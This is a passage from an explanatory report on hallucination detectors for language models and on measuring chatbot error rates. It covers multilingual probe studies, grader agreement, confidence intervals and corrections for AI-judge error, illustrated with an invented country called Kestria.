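While a model produces an answer, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A trained detector, or *probe*, is a small program that learns which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany wrong answers. To build one, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, save the activations and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they train the detector on most of the examples and test it on the rest.

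Once trained, a detector needs only one answer, so it takes much less computation than repeated sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists newer detectors of this kind, including some for long answers and some that estimate semantic entropy without repeated samples.

Trained detectors can also catch some stable errors. Tan and colleagues' detectors scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy missed. On common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Models therefore seem to carry some sign that an answer is wrong even when they repeat it every time.

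Detectors do worse on questions unlike those in their training. When Tan and colleagues trained one on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, it scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained detector scored lower overall than semantic entropy (0.69 against 0.79). They used a simpler design and trained it on only 400 questions from each set, which may explain part of the difference.

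#### Do detectors fail in lower-resource languages?

Models make more errors in languages with less training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also do worse in those languages. They compared English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four open-weight models from the Mistral and Llama families with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

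Three of the five tasks asked for a place's capital, country or official language, with about 2,400 to 2,500 questions each. The other two used multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities and didn't cover Urdu. The researchers compared trained detectors with SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

The table gives the results for capitals, averaged over the four models. The first row is the percentage of correct answers, and the others are AUROC scores.

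| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Detector trained in the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Detector trained only in English | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The models got only a third as many answers right in Urdu as in English, but a detector trained in Urdu scored only 0.10 lower. On questions about official languages, the same type of detector did slightly better in Urdu (0.86) than in English (0.84), although the models' accuracy fell from 81% in English to 38% in Urdu. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because it is a choice between "right" and "wrong", while a model has to choose each token of an answer from a huge vocabulary.

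The result was weaker for the academic questions. In the humanities, the score fell from 0.76 in English to 0.62 in Bengali, and for the smallest model it was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

A detector trained only in English also performed close to chance in Urdu. Training one on all five languages recovered most of the loss, but this requires answers marked right or wrong in every language. For the capitals task, that meant about 2,000 Urdu questions with known answers. A developer who wanted a detector for local law would first need people to look up many laws.

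The models' accuracy may have fallen slightly less than the table suggests. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, which penalises alternative spellings. For capitals in Urdu, this method agreed with a human grader on 40 of 50 answers, and most of its mistakes outside English were right answers marked wrong.

A detector that works equally well in two languages still misses more errors in the language where the model is less accurate. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 35% of right ones in both English and Urdu. Given the accuracy figures for capitals, 12% of the unflagged English answers would be wrong, compared with 57% of the unflagged Urdu ones.

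The study also compared languages, not places. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B answered correctly in English and German but incorrectly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The results don't show whether a detector would work for English questions about a small town's bylaws.

#### Who can use one

A detector that uses a model's activations needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to ordinary users of their chatbots. An outsider might be able to use a second model's activations instead. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another and trained a detector on the second model's activations. On self-consistent science errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used Qwen's own. They tested this method only on open-weight models, not on closed chatbots.

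No detector of this kind can know about a law that changed after the model's training, because nothing inside the model reflects the change.

### Which check catches which error

None of these studies sorted errors into the six kinds that matter for local institutions, so the entries below are inferences from how each method works and from tests on other subjects.

| Kind of error | Repeated sampling | Comparison with retrieved text | Trained detector |
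|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Often catches it, because made-up details tend to vary | Catches it if a complete register is online, but may miss it if other pages repeat the invention | Often catches it, if trained on similar questions in the same language |
| Wrong-jurisdiction answer | Usually misses it, because the other country's rule is stable | Catches it if the claim names the place and the program finds that place's law | Uncertain, because the model may have learned the other country's rule well |
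| Outdated answer | Usually misses it | Catches it if the program finds the version in force on the right date | Misses changes made after the model's training |
| Wrong category | Catches it only if the model wavers between categories | Catches it if the program finds the right authority's list | Uncertain |
| Wrong detail under a real name | Often catches wrong dates and section numbers | Catches it if the program reads the provision or entry itself | Often catches it, if trained on similar questions |
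| Rule stated as practice, or the reverse | Usually misses it | Usually misses it, because few pages record local practice | Uncertain |

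## Measuring an error rate with human and AI graders

Suppose a student union in Kestria, the invented country from the earlier examples, wants to know how often a chatbot gives students false information. Its staff ask the chatbot 200 questions and check the replies against official records. Of the replies, 100 are right and complete, 20 are right but leave out something the student needs, 62 contain an error, and 18 are refusals. The union could publish any of five rates based on these counts.

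| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an error, out of all questions | 62 / 200 | 31% |
| Replies with an error, out of questions the chatbot answered | 62 / 182 | 34% |
| Errors and incomplete answers, out of all questions | 82 / 200 | 41% |
| Errors and incomplete answers, out of questions the chatbot answered | 82 / 182 | 45% |
| Anything except a right and complete answer | 100 / 200 | 50% |

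A student who has just received an answer would want the second rate. A university considering putting the chatbot on its website may care more about the last. The examples below use the first, 31%.

### Refusals and incomplete answers

A model can lower its error rate by saying less. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked 20 models to list everything they could about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles. It measured the share of each model's statements that the reference texts supported, and the share of the reference facts that the model mentioned. GPT-5 Nano had the highest share of supported statements, 92.8%, but mentioned only 8.9% of the facts. Gemini 3 Flash had 64.0% of its statements supported and mentioned 34.9% of the facts. Judging by support alone would make GPT-5 Nano seem far more useful than Gemini 3 Flash.

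Refusing is sometimes the only right response. The same study tested three models with questions about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout made statements about 91. A test can't detect this fault if every question has an answer, so the union should include questions about a few made-up campuses and laws.

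Graders need a rule for incomplete answers before they start. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person and two AI judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Each judge agreed with the person about 84% of the time if "incomplete" counted as a match. If it didn't, agreement was 69% for Claude and 54% for Llama, so the rule determined whether one judge looked better than the other.

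### Choosing the questions

Questions from real users give the most relevant error rate, because they include the vague wording and false assumptions that exam writers remove. They take more work, though, since somebody has to find the official answer to each one. The union should draw them at random from a log, such as its help desk's emails, because staff who pick questions from memory will probably pick the strange ones.

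Whether to name the country in the questions depends on what the union wants to measure. If the questions don't mention Kestria, a wrong answer may mean that the chatbot lacks the rule or that it assumed another country. Asking every question with and without the country's name separates these two causes. If the error rate is 31% without the name and 20% with it, about a third of the errors disappear once the student says where she lives.

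Multiple-choice questions, like those in INCLUDE-2.0, are easy to grade but hide some gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that has learned 60% of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest will score 60% + 10% = 70%, so its error rate is 30% even though it lacks 40% of the facts. Free-text answers remove the lucky guesses and reveal invented details that would not have been among the options.

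The union must also decide whether to leave web search on. A test with search on is usually closer to what students see. The report should give the exact model, the test date, and whether the staff used the ordinary app or a developer interface.

To compare Kestria with its neighbour, the union should ask about the same practical problems in both, as Curran and colleagues did for three cities. Otherwise, one country may have a higher error rate only because its questions were harder.

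### Reference answers go out of date

An answer key from before Kestria raised its fee cap would mark the current figure wrong and the old one right.

Well-known tests have this problem. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular collections of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. Among the questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. One key still gave China as the most populous country. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the old key marked wrong. These percentages are approximate because the software used to find the current answers was right in about 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

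Every reference answer needs a source and the date someone confirmed it. For laws, the date should be the one on which the rule applied.

Answer keys can also be wrong from the start. For the Indian test IndicQuest v2, a language model wrote questions and answers from textbooks, and a second automated step checked them. Human reviewers still removed 20% to 25% of the pairs that passed (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*).

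An expert should help design the questions and the scoring, as well as supply the answers. Norman and colleagues learned this when they wrote medical questions themselves and asked a doctor to answer them. Their automatic scoring rated the doctor's answers as more likely to be hallucinated than GPT-3.5's, partly because the doctor made many factual claims and cited no sources. A registrar's one-line email reply could get a bad score for the same reason.

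### Whether two graders agree

Before grading all 200 answers, two of the union's staff independently grade a practice set of 100 as right or wrong.

| | Second grader: right | Second grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: right | 60 | 10 |
| First grader: wrong | 8 | 22 |

They agree on 82 answers, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first grader marks 70% of answers right and the second 68%. If they handed out these marks at random, both would say "right" on 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the answers and "wrong" on 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6%, for a total of 57.2%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

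*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

*kappa = (0.82 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.58*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect", so the union staff's kappa is just short of substantial. For comparison, *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, reports a kappa of 0.82 between two human graders, and 0.69 and 0.64 between an AI judge and each of those graders.

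The union's staff should review the 18 disputed answers, write a rule for each type of dispute, and then grade a new set. Disputes often come from an unclear standard. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The first gave minimal credit because the answer didn't cite the decisive section of the law. Another thought the section was implicit and accepted the reasoning. Three AI judges gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points, but their closer agreement doesn't show whether a missing section number should matter.

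Kappa also doesn't show whether the graders would report the same error rate. In the union's practice set, one grader finds 30 errors and the other finds 32, so their rates are nearly equal even though they often disagree about which answers are wrong.

### How much 200 answers can show

The union's 31% comes from one sample, and another 200 questions would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences:

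*√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200) = 0.033*

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points for a 95% confidence interval. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples and rare errors, gives an interval of about 25% to 38%. If the union repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. Reducing the margin to three points would take more than 900 questions.

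In the neighbouring country, the chatbot makes 44 errors in 200 answers, or 22%. The gap is nine points, and its standard error combines those of the two rates:

*√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) = 0.044*

The interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 17.6 points. It excludes zero, so the chatbot probably does worse on Kestria, but the difference could be trivial or very large. The result is also fragile, because the interval would include zero if the graders changed a single Kestrian verdict from wrong to right, and they disagreed on 18 of 100 answers.

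This calculation treats the two sets of questions as unrelated. If the union asked about the same 200 problems in both countries, it can compare the two answers to each problem. Suppose the chatbot errs on 38 problems only for Kestria, on 20 only for the neighbouring country, and on 24 for both. The gap is still nine points, but the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 16.4 points.

Counting claims instead of answers can make a sample look bigger than it is, because one mistake, such as describing the wrong country, can produce five false claims in the same answer. Suppose the 200 checked items are claims from 40 answers, with five in each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.3. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which raises the margin of error from 6.4 to 9.5 points. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole answers and measuring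 how much the error rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, does this with whole papers.

### Text matching and AI judges

Human graders are too slow for 10,000 answers. Instead, a program can check each answer for the reference answer's exact words, or an AI judge can decide whether the two mean the same thing. Jain and colleagues used both methods on the same answers to IndicQuest v2, a set of 3,471 questions in English about Indian law, history, sport and other subjects. Each question has a reference answer of one to five words. Six models answered without search, and Gemma 3 12B, a small model, was the judge. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct.

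| Model | AI judge | Exact text match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.1 | 37.8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 18.2 |

Every model scores 17 to 25 points lower with text matching. The order hardly changes, with only the second and third models swapping places, so either method would do for choosing a model. For an error rate, the choice matters enormously. The share of Gemini's answers not marked correct is 13% with the judge and 38% with text matching. (Both figures may include blank answers, which the instructions allowed.)

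Text matching also distorts comparisons between subjects. When text matching replaces the judge, Gemini's score falls from 89.7% to 85.6% on law and from 87.6% to 53.7% on geography. According to Jain and colleagues, scores fall most when answers are Indian words with several accepted spellings. The weapon *Waghnakh*, for example, can also be spelled *Vagh Nakh*. Models would likewise appear to get a town wrong if its name had three spellings in the Latin alphabet.

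The true scores are probably higher than the text-matching scores but could be lower than the judge's. The researchers didn't compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and they acknowledge that such a study is still needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have raised its score.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people grade some of the same answers, the union can estimate how often the judge is wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of right answers that it passes. The judge flags an answer either because the answer is wrong and the judge catches it, or because the answer is right and the judge makes a mistake:

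*flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

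*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test with questions about Korean statutes, shows why a correction can be necessary. Human graders found errors in 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the AI judge flagged 37.9%. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough. Its kappa with the human graders works out at 0.74, higher than the 0.58 between the union's two graders, but the error rate it reports is still about ten points too high.

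Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 30% of 2,000 Kestrian answers. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%.

#### When grading by hand is better

The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than 2,000 answers would normally give, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If they come from 100 wrong and 100 right answers that people graded, the margin is about seven percentage points. If the union had ignored the judge and graded 200 random answers by hand, the margin would have been about six points.

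*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when an LLM judge is worth using. If the true error rate is near 30% and the judge is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, its sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 0.87. Otherwise, the same amount of human grading gives a more precise result by itself, even if the judge can grade unlimited answers. None of seven judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

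#### When the judge flags almost nothing

A judge may flag few answers because it misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of the conversations, the true share with defects could be from 29% to 56%, though the paper treats this as a rough illustration. The formula behind this range can't correct the result for one batch, which had no flags at all.

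The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags fewer answers than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That is reasonable, but a rate of zero doesn't prove that there were no errors.

### When the judge is worse on some places

Suppose the judge flags 30% of the answers about Kestria and 30% of those about its neighbour, so the chatbot looks equally reliable on both countries. The judge's specificity is 0.90 in each case. Its sensitivity is 0.85 for the neighbour, so the true error rate there is 27%. For Kestria, the judge's sensitivity is only 0.60, because it has the same gaps in its training as the chatbot, and the true error rate is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%.

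The order of the two countries can even reverse. If the judge flagged 28% of the Kestrian answers, Kestria would seem to have a slightly lower error rate than its neighbour, although Kestria's true rate would be 36%. Applying the judge's sensitivity on the neighbour's answers to both countries wouldn't help, since it would put Kestria's rate at 24%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal between two models rather than two places. The same judge graded both models' answers to biology questions, but its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where 0 means that the judge flags right and wrong answers at the same rate. A correction that used one set of estimates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, and the ranking looked reliable. The union should therefore grade a sample by hand in each country.

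Researchers often don't check AI judges against human grades in the languages where the check matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges, mostly in several languages. Only 23 compared the judge with human grades or other trusted labels, and some of those did so only in English. One of the reviewed studies found that verdicts were only weakly consistent across 25 languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the human graders disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages. A judge that scores too generously misses errors, which would make the error rate look too low.

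#### A judge can ignore the official answer

Giving the judge a reference answer should make up for gaps in its training. Research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) indicates that judges without one tend to accept too many wrong answers. But a judge may not follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced reference answers with false ones and told 13 models to grade by the replacements. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements, and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given.

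An AI judge that has learned another country's rule can mark a correct local rule as false. If Kestria allows 14 days for a refund and most of the judge's training text says 30, the judge may mark "14 days" wrong even when it is given the regulation. GPT-5 was much less affected, losing at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. The union can test its own judge with 20 correct answers that differ from the neighbour's rules.

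#### A judge can reject true statements

In *Beyond Questions*, the judge compared each statement with ten short passages from Wikipedia and other websites. Giordano and Razniewski tested it by submitting their own reference facts as if a model had produced them. The judge accepted 91.2% of the facts from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from other web pages. It accepted 2.2% of facts that the researchers had falsified.

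They attribute most of the rejections to searches that missed the right passage and to web facts that were garbled or off topic. Sometimes the passage was just less precise than the answer. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, and the judge didn't confirm this because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

This matters for small institutions, which often have no Wikipedia article. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are false in each of two towns, one documented on Wikipedia and the other only on scattered web pages. With these acceptance rates, the judge would fail to confirm 18% of the statements about the first town and 49% of those about the second. The 49% is probably too high, since some of the rejected web facts were already bad. Still, "unsupported" is a much safer label than "false" for statements the judge doesn't confirm.

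### A checklist for reading a published error rate

- **What is the rate a share of?** Look for the number of questions, answers or claims, and whether it includes refusals.
- **What counts as an error?** A rate that includes incomplete answers can't be compared with one that doesn't.
- **Where did the questions come from?** Exam items and questions chosen for their difficulty don't give the rate for ordinary users.
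- **Did the questions name the country?** If not, some errors may be answers for the wrong jurisdiction.
- **Could the model guess?** With four options, a quarter of blind guesses are right.
- **Which system did the researchers test, and when?** The name should include the version, and the report should state whether search was on.
- **How old are the reference answers?** Check two or three that could have changed since.
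- **Who graded the answers?** For human graders, look for kappa. For an AI judge, look for sensitivity and specificity in the places and languages that the rate covers.
- **How wide is the interval?** If the report gives only the counts, √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of answers) × 1.96 gives an approximate margin.
- **Is a gap between two places bigger than its own interval?** Also check that both places got comparable questions and that the judge was equally good on both.
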